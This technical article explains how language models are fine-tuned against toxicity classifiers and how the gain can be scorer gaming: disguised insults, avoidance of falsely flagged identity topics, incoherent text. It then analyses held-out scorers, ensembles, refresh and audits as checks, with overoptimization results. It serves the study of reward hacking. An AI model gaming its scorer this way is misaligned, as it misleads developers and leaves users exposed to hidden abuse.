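# Checking whether toxicity fine-tuning improved a language model or only its classifier score

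## How a model is trained against a toxicity score, and how it can game the score

Toxicity fine-tuning is further training that makes an existing language model produce less insulting, threatening or hateful text. Models need it because they learn from enormous collections of web pages, some of which contain abuse. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half, gave the first halves to five language models as prompts, and collected 25 continuations per prompt from each model. Depending on the model, 44 to 60 per cent of even the harmless prompts led to at least one continuation that an automatic classifier rated toxic.

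Fine-tuning involves far more text than people can read, so developers score it with a toxicity classifier, a program trained on comments that people have labelled. When a language model is trained to improve that score, the classifier is its training scorer. Every such classifier rates some toxic outputs as harmless (missed outputs) and some harmless outputs as toxic (false alarms). Training rewards any improvement in the score, so the model can also improve its score by exploiting these mistakes. Scorer gaming is a gain in the training scorer's score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. A developer who looks only at the improved score cannot tell whether the model became less toxic or only better at getting past the classifier.

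### Two common scorers

Perspective API is a free web service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to rate online comments. It became the default toxicity scorer in research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collected 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the training comments had looser instructions, which counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive others away.

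The service returns a score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability and counted an output as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real body of text is, so a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of toxicity in other text.

How closely the Perspective score matches human judgement also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text. Three members of Gehman's team rated 100 web documents and 100 outputs of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of the documents but only 80 per cent of the outputs, and the correlation between their ratings and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but a classifier trained on comments by people would be expected to do worse on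 a model's text. Fine-tuning relies on the classifier to score model outputs, where it is weaker, and those outputs keep changing during training.

The other common scorer is toxic-bert, a downloadable classifier that Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary. It is a version of BERT, Google's general text-reading network, trained on Wikipedia comments from a competition that Jigsaw ran in 2018. It gives separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. Because anyone can keep a copy, a researcher can rerun an old measurement, which was never guaranteed with Perspective. However, Hanu warns in *Detoxify* that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from those in her own software library. Hartmann and colleagues add that the whole Detoxify family is trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea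 of toxicity.

### The training loop and the KL penalty

In each round of training, the model receives a prompt and writes a continuation, a classifier scores the text for toxicity, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters towards better scores. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of this loop to train GPT-2 large in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), Perspective scored the text, and the reward was 1 minus the score. For the prompt "The new neighbours are", the continuation "a bunch of idiots" might score 0.85 for toxicity and get a reward of 0.15, while "quiet, apart from the dog" might score 0.05 and get 0.95.

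The adjustment usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where the "policy" is the language model being trained. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the model can expect from a given point in the text. PPO makes the tokens in a continuation more probable if it earns more than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it earns less. It also caps the size of each change so that one unusual batch cannot alter the model too much. The scorer stays frozen throughout. Wu and colleagues state this for their runs, and note that Perspective had never been trained on outputs of the model it was scoring. When the scorer is trained on people's preferences between outputs, the same method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the scorer is called a reward model.

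With nothing else in the loop, the model would drift towards whatever text the scorer likes best, sensible or not. The standard restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the training objective subtracts a multiple of it:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

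Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, r the reward, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, and β a weight. In practice, each token a that follows text s adds a penalty of β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ). If the starting model gave a token 2 per cent probability and the trained model gives it 20 per cent, the logarithm is about 2.3. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that one token is 0.23, which is large when the whole reward lies between 0 and 1.

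The weight β can change during training. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) sets a target for the divergence, raises β when the model has moved further than the target, and lowers it when the model has moved less. With the usual setting, β changes by at most 2 per cent at each update. The penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. Rewording an insult so that the classifier passes it may move the model as far as dropping the insult would, in which case both receive the same penalty.

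### Training on the worst outcomes: CVaR

Ordinary RLHF improves the average reward, and in an average many good outputs can make up for a few terrible ones. For toxicity the terrible ones are the point. Tail-risk fine-tuning therefore looks only at the tail, the worst small fraction of outputs by some score. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a quantity borrowed from finance. For a reward Z and a fraction α between 0 and 1,

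CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≤ q_α(Z) ]

where q_α(Z) is the α-quantile, the smallest value at or below which at least a fraction α of the outcomes lies. In words, CVaR is the average reward among the worst α of outcomes.

Take ten outputs with these rewards (1 minus toxicity):

0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10

The mean of the ten rewards is 0.738. With α = 0.2, the tail is the worst two of the ten, the quantile is 0.30, and CVaR is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. Raising the rewards of 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.95 each lifts the mean to 0.778 and leaves CVaR at 0.20. Raising the worst output's reward from 0.10 to 0.50 also lifts the mean to 0.778, but it doubles CVaR to 0.40. Training on the mean therefore favors both changes equally, while training on CVaR favors only the improvement to the worst output.

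An equivalent formula avoids sorting the outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use it to train one model that a user can set to different values of α:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − Z, 0) ] }

η is the threshold for the tail. At η = 0.30 in the example, only the output at 0.10 falls below the threshold, by 0.20. The average shortfall over the ten outputs is therefore 0.02. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 0.10, and subtracting 0.10 from η gives 0.20 again. Liu and colleagues train a small network to learn the threshold while the language model trains.

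Chaudhary and colleagues took a more direct route, which they named risk-averse RLHF. It runs as follows.

1. Ordinary supervised training on non-toxic examples produces the starting model, which also serves as π_ref.
2. In each of M iterations the model writes continuations for a batch of B prompts, and the frozen reward model scores them. Each prompt with its continuation is an episode, and the reward it collects is its return.
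3. For the first i₀ iterations, PPO trains on the full batch.
4. The algorithm then keeps only the B₀ episodes with the lowest returns, and B₀ shrinks at a constant rate. At iteration i it is B · max(α, 1 − K(i − i₀)), rounded up, where K = (1 − α) / (ρM − i₀) and ρ sets the point in the run at which the shrinking stops.
5. From iteration ρM to the end, B₀ stays at αB.

The method uses only the kept episodes to update the language model and the critic with PPO and to compute the new value of β. With B = 100, M = 100, i₀ = 30, ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.2, it keeps all 100 episodes up to iteration 30, 64 at iteration 60, and 20 from iteration 95 onwards.

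The slow start, with its supervised stage and full batches, first gives the model examples of decent replies to hostile prompts. A model trained only on its failures would rarely see such examples, so it would have little to imitate. Chaudhary and colleagues took this schedule from earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning and reported better toxic-bert classifier scores on the hardest prompts than with ordinary RLHF.

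Liu and colleagues describe the method as improving the worst share of continuations for each prompt. The published algorithm instead generates one continuation per prompt and ranks across the whole batch, so the episodes it keeps will tend to be those with the most provocative prompts. In either version the scorer does the ranking, so its mistakes determine which outputs the later stages of training use.

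### What the published toxicity figures measure

Gehman and colleagues introduced two metrics along with their prompts, and most detoxification papers that use the prompts report them. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations of a prompt and averages it over all prompts. The formula, as *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual benchmark, gives it, is

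EMT = (1/|P|) · Σ over p in P of max over i of t( f(p) )

with P the set of prompts, f(p) a continuation by the model, i the number of the attempt and t the scorer. The other metric, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Untreated GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on harmless prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, with toxicity probabilities of 0.48 and 0.88.

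Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both measure the tail of a model's outputs, so they make the model look worse than it is in everyday use. Expected maximum toxicity is in effect CVaR at α = 1/25 for each prompt, measured in toxicity, whereas training uses reward. If the continuations were independent and the prompts all alike, only about 2.6% of continuations would have to be toxic to give a toxicity probability of 0.48.

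Maximum toxicity scores depend on how many continuations are sampled. Wu and colleagues took the maximum over four continuations and reported 0.192 for untreated GPT-2, while papers that sample 25 report 0.527. Sampling more continuations can raise the maximum but can't lower it, though other differences between the set-ups may also contribute to the gap.

Perspective scores also depend on when they were measured, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) took a published model trained with Quark, an older detoxification method, and scored it again on Perspective in late 2023. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.148, compared with 0.196 in the original paper, and toxicity probability was 0.018, compared with 0.035, although the model had not changed. Hartmann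 and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a later version of Perspective labelled 49 per cent fewer prompts in RealToxicityPrompts as toxic. These drops don't come from gaming the score, but they can look like progress when a table compares new results with old ones. Rerunning old models on Perspective will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

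### Three ways to a better score without a better model

A model can lower its toxicity score by rephrasing an insult instead of removing it. Suppose the original model continues the prompt "My colleague from the coast" with a crude word for stupid people, and the fine-tuned model continues it with "is a pleasure to work with, as long as you explain everything twice." The second version is still an insult, but a classifier that looks for crude words gives it a low score. Gehman and colleagues warned that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs. The review by Hartmann and colleagues lists further gaps in Perspective. Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. It also read only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation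 left out, so abuse after that point would not affect the score. These findings come mostly from text that people wrote. They show how a model could game the score, but showing that a given fine-tuned model has done so requires separate evidence.

Fine-tuning can also push a model away from harmless words and topics that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Suppose the prompt is "At the wedding, my brother" and the model continues with "introduced his husband to our grandmother." If the classifier reacts to any mention of a gay couple, the model gets a higher reward for writing "talked to our grandmother about the weather." The average toxicity score then falls without any insults being removed, and the model becomes a little less able to write about some people's lives. This example is invented, but in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and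 colleagues list African-American English and reclaimed slurs among the other things Perspective flags too often. Hanu's documentation for toxic-bert similarly warns that swearing or insulting words will probably be rated toxic whatever the tone, even when the writer is joking at his own expense. A model trained against that classifier could improve its score by avoiding sentences like "I'm such an idiot, I locked myself out again."

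The model can also lower its toxicity score by writing incoherent or repetitive text, such as "The of and report is the the" or "Yes. Yes. Yes." The classifier is correct to rate these strings as harmless. But training against the score assumes that the model will keep writing usable sentences as it becomes less toxic, and here that assumption fails.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues train a model with verbal labels instead of a numerical reward. Perspective scores the model's continuations, the method sorts them into five bands labelled from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and the model learns to write the kind of continuation that goes with each label. After training, users ask it for "nontoxic" text. The method does not use PPO, but it puts the same pressure on the model to get low Perspective scores, and they report that the KL penalty was important for avoiding a low-toxicity model that would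 output only gibberish. With the penalty at a weight of 0.05, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.082. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model and is a rough gauge of fluency, rose only from 11.31 to 12.31. Some older methods that steer the choice of words without retraining the model had much higher perplexities, of 32 and 60, in the same comparison.

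They could drop the penalty in their summarisation and dialogue experiments without losing fluency. They guess that this is because those runs began from a model already fine-tuned for a clearly defined task, while the toxicity run began from a raw model that had only a few words to continue. If they are right, the danger is greatest in the set-up that most of the toxicity literature uses.

Chaudhary and colleagues checked for a related collapse, in which the model keeps repeating a pleasant word such as "great" to offset an ugly prompt. They tracked output length throughout training and found that risk-averse training produced about as many tokens as ordinary RLHF, or more. However, lowering α to concentrate harder on the tail worsened perplexity. On their movie-review task, where the reward was positive sentiment, cutting α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity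 from 46.3 to 48.6.

Perplexity is good for detecting incoherent text but poor for detecting empty replies, since a bland evasion can be fluent. In the dialogue experiments of Abadal Lloret and colleagues, a model trained with a rival method that used numerical scores became less harmful by becoming less helpful, either declining to answer or giving unrelated replies. Such replies get low toxicity scores and can also be fluent, so detecting them requires a scorer that checks whether the reply answered the question, like the one used in those experiments.

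### The four checks

Researchers and developers have four main ways to find out whether a better score reflects a better model. They can rate the finished model's outputs with a held-out scorer, which is a classifier or an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to rate text) that was not used in training. They can use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several scorers, for example by taking the mean or minimum, so that mistakes only one scorer makes count for less. They can refresh the training scorer by retraining it during fine-tuning on newly labelled outputs of the model, often ones chosen because they fooled it. They can also run a human audit, in which people read and rate a chosen sample of the outputs.

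## Theory: which scorer errors each check can reveal

The four checks differ in which of a scorer's mistakes they can expose. To work out which, write the score that a classifier gives an output as a sum, with higher values meaning less toxic:

S = T + C + E

T is the output's true quality, meaning how harmless it is. C is the shared error, the part of this scorer's mistake that other scorers also make on the same output. E is the private error, the part that only this scorer makes. If every available classifier passes the backhanded compliment about the colleague who needs everything explained twice as friendly, the undeserved part of its score is shared error, but if toxic-bert passes it and the other classifiers flag it, the undeserved part is private error.

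### One scorer, a held-out scorer and an average of four

Suppose T, C and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1, 0.5 and 0.5. S then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. Training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs. A simple way to model this is to select outputs with S = 2, which is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean.

When independent Gaussian quantities add up to a known total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. With all averages at zero, it is

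E[T | S = s] = s · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(C) + Var(E))

T accounts for half of the total variance, so the selected outputs have a true gain of 1.0. Shared error and private error add 0.5 each, so the developer reports an improvement of 2.0.

Suppose a held-out scorer, which shares C with the training scorer but has its own private error, scores the same outputs. Training never selected on that private error, so it averages zero over the selected outputs, and the held-out scorer gives them 1.5. The drop from 2.0 to 1.5 exposes half of the false gain. In general, the exposed fraction is Var(E) / (Var(C) + Var(E)). The held-out score could range from 1.0 if the two scorers shared no errors, which would expose the whole false gain, to 2.0 if they shared all of them, which would expose none of it. Two classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments probably share many of their errors.

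An ensemble that averages four such scorers leaves T and C unchanged and cuts the variance of the private part by a factor of four, to 0.125. The total variance falls to 1.625 and the standard deviation to 1.27. For a fair comparison, the selection pressure should stay at 1.41 standard deviations, which now corresponds to a score of 1.80.

| | One scorer | Average of four | Average of very many |
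|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the selected outputs | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| True gain | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Shared error | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Private error | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Score from a held-out scorer with the same shared error | 1.50 | 1.66 | 1.73 |

Averaging removes only private error. Shared error grows slightly, because with less private error to select on, the same selection pressure acts more strongly on everything else. Adding more such scorers cannot raise the true gain above 1.15. Four scorers with the same total error variance but no shared error would reach 1.26, so finding scorers that fail differently helps more than adding scorers of the same kind.

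The bottom row combines the two checks. The held-out scorer exposed half of the false gain against a single training scorer, but it exposes only 0.14 out of 0.69, about a fifth, against the average of four. The ensemble has already removed most of what this held-out scorer could have found, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that the gain is real. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which the reward from a panel of evaluators kept rising while the model's accuracy on maths problems fell.

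### When averaging helps, and why disagreement cannot find shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case. They first put the scorers on a common scale. A score is then the true quality of the response, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. For J scorers whose errors each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

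σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

In the worked example, σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and J = 4, so the variance of the panel's average error is 0.625, with 0.5 from shared error and 0.125 from private error. An average of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers would have the same variance. That number is 1.6 here, and it would stay below 2 however many such scorers were added.

When the scorers differ in quality, the variance of their averaged error is the mean of all the entries in their error covariance matrix. Averaging therefore helps more when the scorers' errors are less correlated, and it can hurt if one scorer is bad enough. For example, averaging two scorers with uncorrelated errors of variance 0.5 and 4 gives an error variance of 1.125, which is worse than the better scorer's 0.5. Afrin and Shihab note that unequal weights can minimise the variance if the covariances are known.

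Disagreement within the ensemble comes from the scorers' private errors and doesn't reveal the error they share, so all the scorers can agree about an output and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. After prompt offsets are removed, its expected value is σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J. In the worked example that is 0.375, and it would stay at 0.375 if the variance of the shared error doubled from 0.5 to 1.

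Their proof that nothing else in the scores can help uses any amount h that varies from response to response. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A model that has stopped insulting people and a model whose insults now get past every scorer can therefore produce identical tables of scores. Telling them apart requires information from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

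Human audits can provide such information if the sample includes outputs on which the scorers agree. Refreshing the scorer also provides it when people supply the new labels. If an LLM judge supplies them, the refreshed scorer learns the judge's errors.

A held-out scorer is a weaker source because its own errors enter the measurement. Afrin and Shihab prove that when an ensemble's errors are measured against one noisy held-out scorer, the noise is indistinguishable from an error that all the members share. In their simulation, the true variance of the averaged error was 0.625, but the estimate rose to 0.871, 1.121 and 1.626 as they added noise of variance 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Taking the covariance between the errors measured against two held-out scorers brought the estimate back to about 0.62. This works only if the two scorers' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's.

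In the worked example, a held-out scorer with the same C cancels the shared error out of every comparison but adds its own private error, of variance 0.5, to each one. The measured variance would be the correct 0.625, even though it includes none of the real shared error.

### A guarantee for picking the best of K outputs

Afrin and Shihab also analyse a simple form of optimisation. A model writes K responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest average score wins. If v is the variance bound for the averaged error, then apart from the prompt offset, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

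√( 2 · v · ln K )

and its true quality falls short of the best response in the batch by at most twice that amount. With K = 32, the bound on the overstatement is 2.63 for a single scorer with v = 1 and 2.08 for the panel of four with v = 0.625. The bound grows slowly with search. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises the panel's figure from 2.08 to 2.94.

The guarantee requires that extreme scorer errors be no more common than under a Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than a known variance. It also requires that the responses come from a declared distribution. The K responses may depend on one another, and later ones may depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and meet the same limit on extremes given everything that came before. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the model toward outputs on which the scorers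 are no longer accurate. The theorem therefore applies much better to choosing among a model's outputs than to fine-tuning the model.

They tested the bound on simulated Gaussian errors in 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K. The average loss in true quality was never more than 11.6 per cent of its bound, so the bound held but was loose.

Their tests with real scorers used reward models from three model families, and none of them concerned toxicity. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent scorers. With 32 responses to choose from, using the panel instead of a single scorer cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss in quality relative to the best response shrank much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. All these figures use a held-out reward model's scores as the true quality.

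On school maths problems, whose answers can be checked, a panel of five scorers picked a correct response 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers did on average, and no more complex rule for combining the scores reliably beat the mean. The model solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so these comparisons rest on few correct responses. Afrin and Shihab also compared two held-out reward models from different families. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Toxicity prompts are open-ended, so the choice of held-out scorer could matter a great deal for them.

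### Missed outputs and false alarms in CVaR training

So far an error in either direction has counted the same. Tail-risk fine-tuning treats the two directions differently, because the scorer decides which outputs the update uses. Chaudhary and colleagues start from a standard formula for CVaR training, in which output i with reward R_i enters the update with the weight

(R_i − q) / (αB) if R_i ≤ q, and 0 otherwise

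where q is the threshold of the tail, α the tail fraction and B the batch size. A toxic output that the scorer rates as harmless has a reward above q, so its weight is zero. A harmless output that the scorer rates as toxic lands in the tail and gets the full weight. With α = 0.2, the factor 1/(αB) is five times what an output would get in training on the whole batch.

Ordinary RLHF handles missed outputs worse than CVaR training in one respect, because it gives them a high reward and so makes them more likely, while CVaR training leaves them out of the update. Missed outputs can still become more likely under CVaR training, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one and any probability removed from the tail must go to other outputs. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a crude insult 20 per cent of the time, a coded insult that the scorer misses 10 per cent of the time,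 and something harmless otherwise. If training removes the crude insults and the rest grow in proportion, the coded insults rise to 12.5 per cent. Chaudhary and colleagues simplify the formula by running PPO on the lowest-scoring outputs, which may make some of those outputs more likely but still leaves the missed outputs out of the update.

In the Gaussian example, the fifth of outputs that S scores worst has an average score of −1.98 and an average true quality of −0.99, so half of its apparent badness is scorer error. Only about 57 per cent of these outputs are truly in the worst fifth, and about one in ten is truly better than average.

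False alarms make up a larger share of flagged outputs when toxicity is rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, a scorer that misses a fifth of toxic outputs and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones will flag 16 toxic outputs and 49 harmless ones, so three quarters of the flagged outputs are false alarms. If training reduces the number of toxic outputs to five, the scorer will flag four of them and about 50 harmless ones, and 93 per cent of the flagged outputs will be false alarms. As training removes real abuse, a growing share of the remaining pressure falls on harmless sentences like the one about the brother's husband.

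Ranking across prompts makes this worse. The prompt offsets in Afrin and Shihab's model cancel when a scorer compares responses to the same prompt, but Chaudhary and colleagues rank a batch of different prompts together. If a scorer marks down every continuation of the wedding prompt, that prompt will keep appearing in the tail whatever the model writes.

An experiment in supervised learning, with mislabelled examples in place of false alarms, supports the same conclusion. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to predict whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR training gave lower and less stable accuracy than training on the average loss. It became stable after they removed the 1,000 examples, out of 5,049, that were hardest to fit. They then flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, which hurt average-loss training slightly and CVaR training badly. *Distributionally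 Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives the general reason: CVaR-like objectives put weight on points with large losses, which robust statistics treats as the least reliable.

Zhai and colleagues propose discarding a small fraction of the hardest examples before computing CVaR. This may not work for toxicity, because the outputs with the worst scores will include the crudest real abuse along with the false alarms. Discarding them also doesn't help with toxic outputs that the scorer misses.

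Taking the minimum of several scores catches more toxic outputs but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose four scorers each miss 20 per cent of toxic outputs and flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, independently. Only 0.16 per cent of toxic outputs then escape all four scorers, but 18.5 per cent of harmless outputs get a flag from at least one. CVaR training would then concentrate on this larger set of false alarms. If the scorers all miss the same toxic outputs, taking the minimum adds false alarms without catching any more toxic outputs.

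### Two ways to measure the tail with a held-out scorer

A developer who measures the tail with the training scorer selects outputs the same way training did, so the measurement also leaves out the outputs that scorer missed. A held-out scorer can help by rating the outputs that the training scorer ranks worst, or by ranking all the outputs itself and averaging its own worst fraction. An invented example shows why a developer needs both figures. It has four kinds of output, and the held-out scorer rates them all correctly.

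| Kind of output | Training scorer's reward | Held-out scorer's reward | Before training | Model that rewords insults | Model that drops insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Backhanded compliment | 0.97 | 0.20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Joke at the writer's own expense | 0.20 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The last three columns give the number of outputs out of 100. With α = 0.2, the tail is the worst 20 outputs, and the three possible measurements are as follows.

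| Average reward in the tail | Before training | Model that rewords insults | Model that drops insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scorer's tail, rated by the training scorer | 0.150 | 0.950 | 0.575 |
| Training scorer's tail, rated by the held-out scorer | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| Held-out scorer's own tail | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.925 |

The training scorer ranks the model that still insults people in a fifth of its outputs above the one that has stopped. Rescoring the training scorer's tail with the held-out scorer doesn't correct this ranking, because that tail never contained the backhanded compliments. It does show how much of the tail consists of false alarms, since it raises the figure for the model that stopped insulting people from 0.575 to 0.925. Only the held-out scorer's own tail reveals the insults reworded as backhanded compliments. If the held-out scorer also rated backhanded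 compliments as non-toxic, all three rows would favour the wrong model.

The held-out scorer's own tail is also flawed because it includes outputs that only that scorer wrongly flags. Using one scorer both to pick the worst outputs and to rate them also exaggerates how bad they are. In the Gaussian example, the held-out scorer gives its own worst fifth an average score of −1.98, although their true quality averages −0.99. It gives the training scorer's worst fifth an average of −1.49. The change in the held-out scorer's tail average from before to after training is therefore more informative than its level.

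For their published tail result, Chaudhary and colleagues averaged toxic-bert's scores for continuations of the prompts with the worst scores. They had also trained against toxic-bert. That average would leave out an abusive reply to a harmless prompt.

Tail measurements also need many outputs. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the worst-case error in learning from measured CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α, and that no method can avoid this without stronger assumptions. They also show that when losses have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, a single observation can change which of two models has the better measured CVaR. Classifier scores between 0 and 1 can't be that extreme, though the raw outputs of a reward model might be. Even with bounded scores, averaging 1,000 tail outputs at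 α = 0.05 requires 20,000 outputs in total.

### What these models assume away

In the Gaussian example, true quality always rises with the score, though only half as fast, so a developer who kept raising the score would still get a better model. Gao and colleagues point out that this contradicts their experiments, in which the true reward eventually fell as the training score kept rising. They attribute most of the decline to scorers failing on text unlike their training data. For example, a scorer may have learned from comments that text without swearwords is usually harmless, but that rule stops being useful once the model hardly ever swears.

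The assumption that error is independent of quality can also fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) keeps the Gaussian shape but lets error and quality vary together. If quality has variance a, total error has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a large score gain that reflects true quality is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). The paper requires a to be greater than b, which keeps this share positive, but without that condition it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1.2, true quality falls by a third of a point for each extra point of score. These values describe a toxicity scorer whose errors are large and most favorable to the most toxic outputs.

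Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors, where large errors tend to come with low quality. In this case, true quality falls to its minimum as selection on the score gets stricter. This shows that the reassuring Gaussian result depends on its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that real toxicity classifiers behave this way.

The decomposition also treats C and E as fixed while the model changes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on held-out data increasingly diverged in how they ranked a model's outputs as RLHF went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Private error can therefore grow during training, and variances estimated on the starting model's outputs will be out of date by the end.

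Scorer refresh is meant to counter this drift, and Gao and colleagues estimate how much it could help. In their fits, the true reward after the model has moved a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) is d · (a − b · log d). Here a and b are fitted constants. Retraining the scorer k times at equal intervals along the way adds b · d · log k to the true reward. It doesn't change the a term, which includes the loss from ordinary noise in the scorer. Gao and colleagues assumed that both constants stay the same from one refresh to the next and left testing this to later work.

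## Experiments with a stand-in for the true reward: held-out reward models and ensembles

There is no record of the true quality of a real model's output, so people have to judge it. Following a single training run closely takes thousands of judgements, and comparing dozens of runs takes far more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues avoided this work by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They defined its scores as the truth, which makes it a gold scorer. Many later experiments on scorer gaming copy this design.

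1. The starting language model writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The gold scorer rates both, and the researchers record which one scored higher.
3. They train a smaller reward model on these recorded choices. It becomes the training scorer.
4. They optimise the language model against the training scorer, either with PPO or by picking the best of n responses (best-of-n selection).
5. At many points along the way, they also rate the outputs with the gold scorer.

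### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the mix of instructions OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Their gold scorer had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The training scorers had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the language model being optimised usually had 1.2 billion. The researchers used the gold scorer to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random mistakes. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They also shifted the scores so that the starting model's outputs averaged 0.

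The paper prints the answers that a training scorer with 12 million parameters scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses sampled | Response with the highest training score | Training score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
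| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The training score can only go up as n grows, while the gold score jumps around. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve that rises, peaks and then falls. With d again for the square root of the KL divergence, and with a and b fitted separately for each method, the two curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

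For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so sampling 1,000 responses corresponds to a divergence of 5.9. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) under best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) under reinforcement learning. For a given a, a larger b therefore makes the decline start sooner. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt, and returns to zero when d = 4. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented, the score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and returns to zero at about d = 12. Past that point the model is worse than it was before training.

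Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still fitted. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the very start, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same formula to methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. So the evidence that the gold score rises and then falls is much stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

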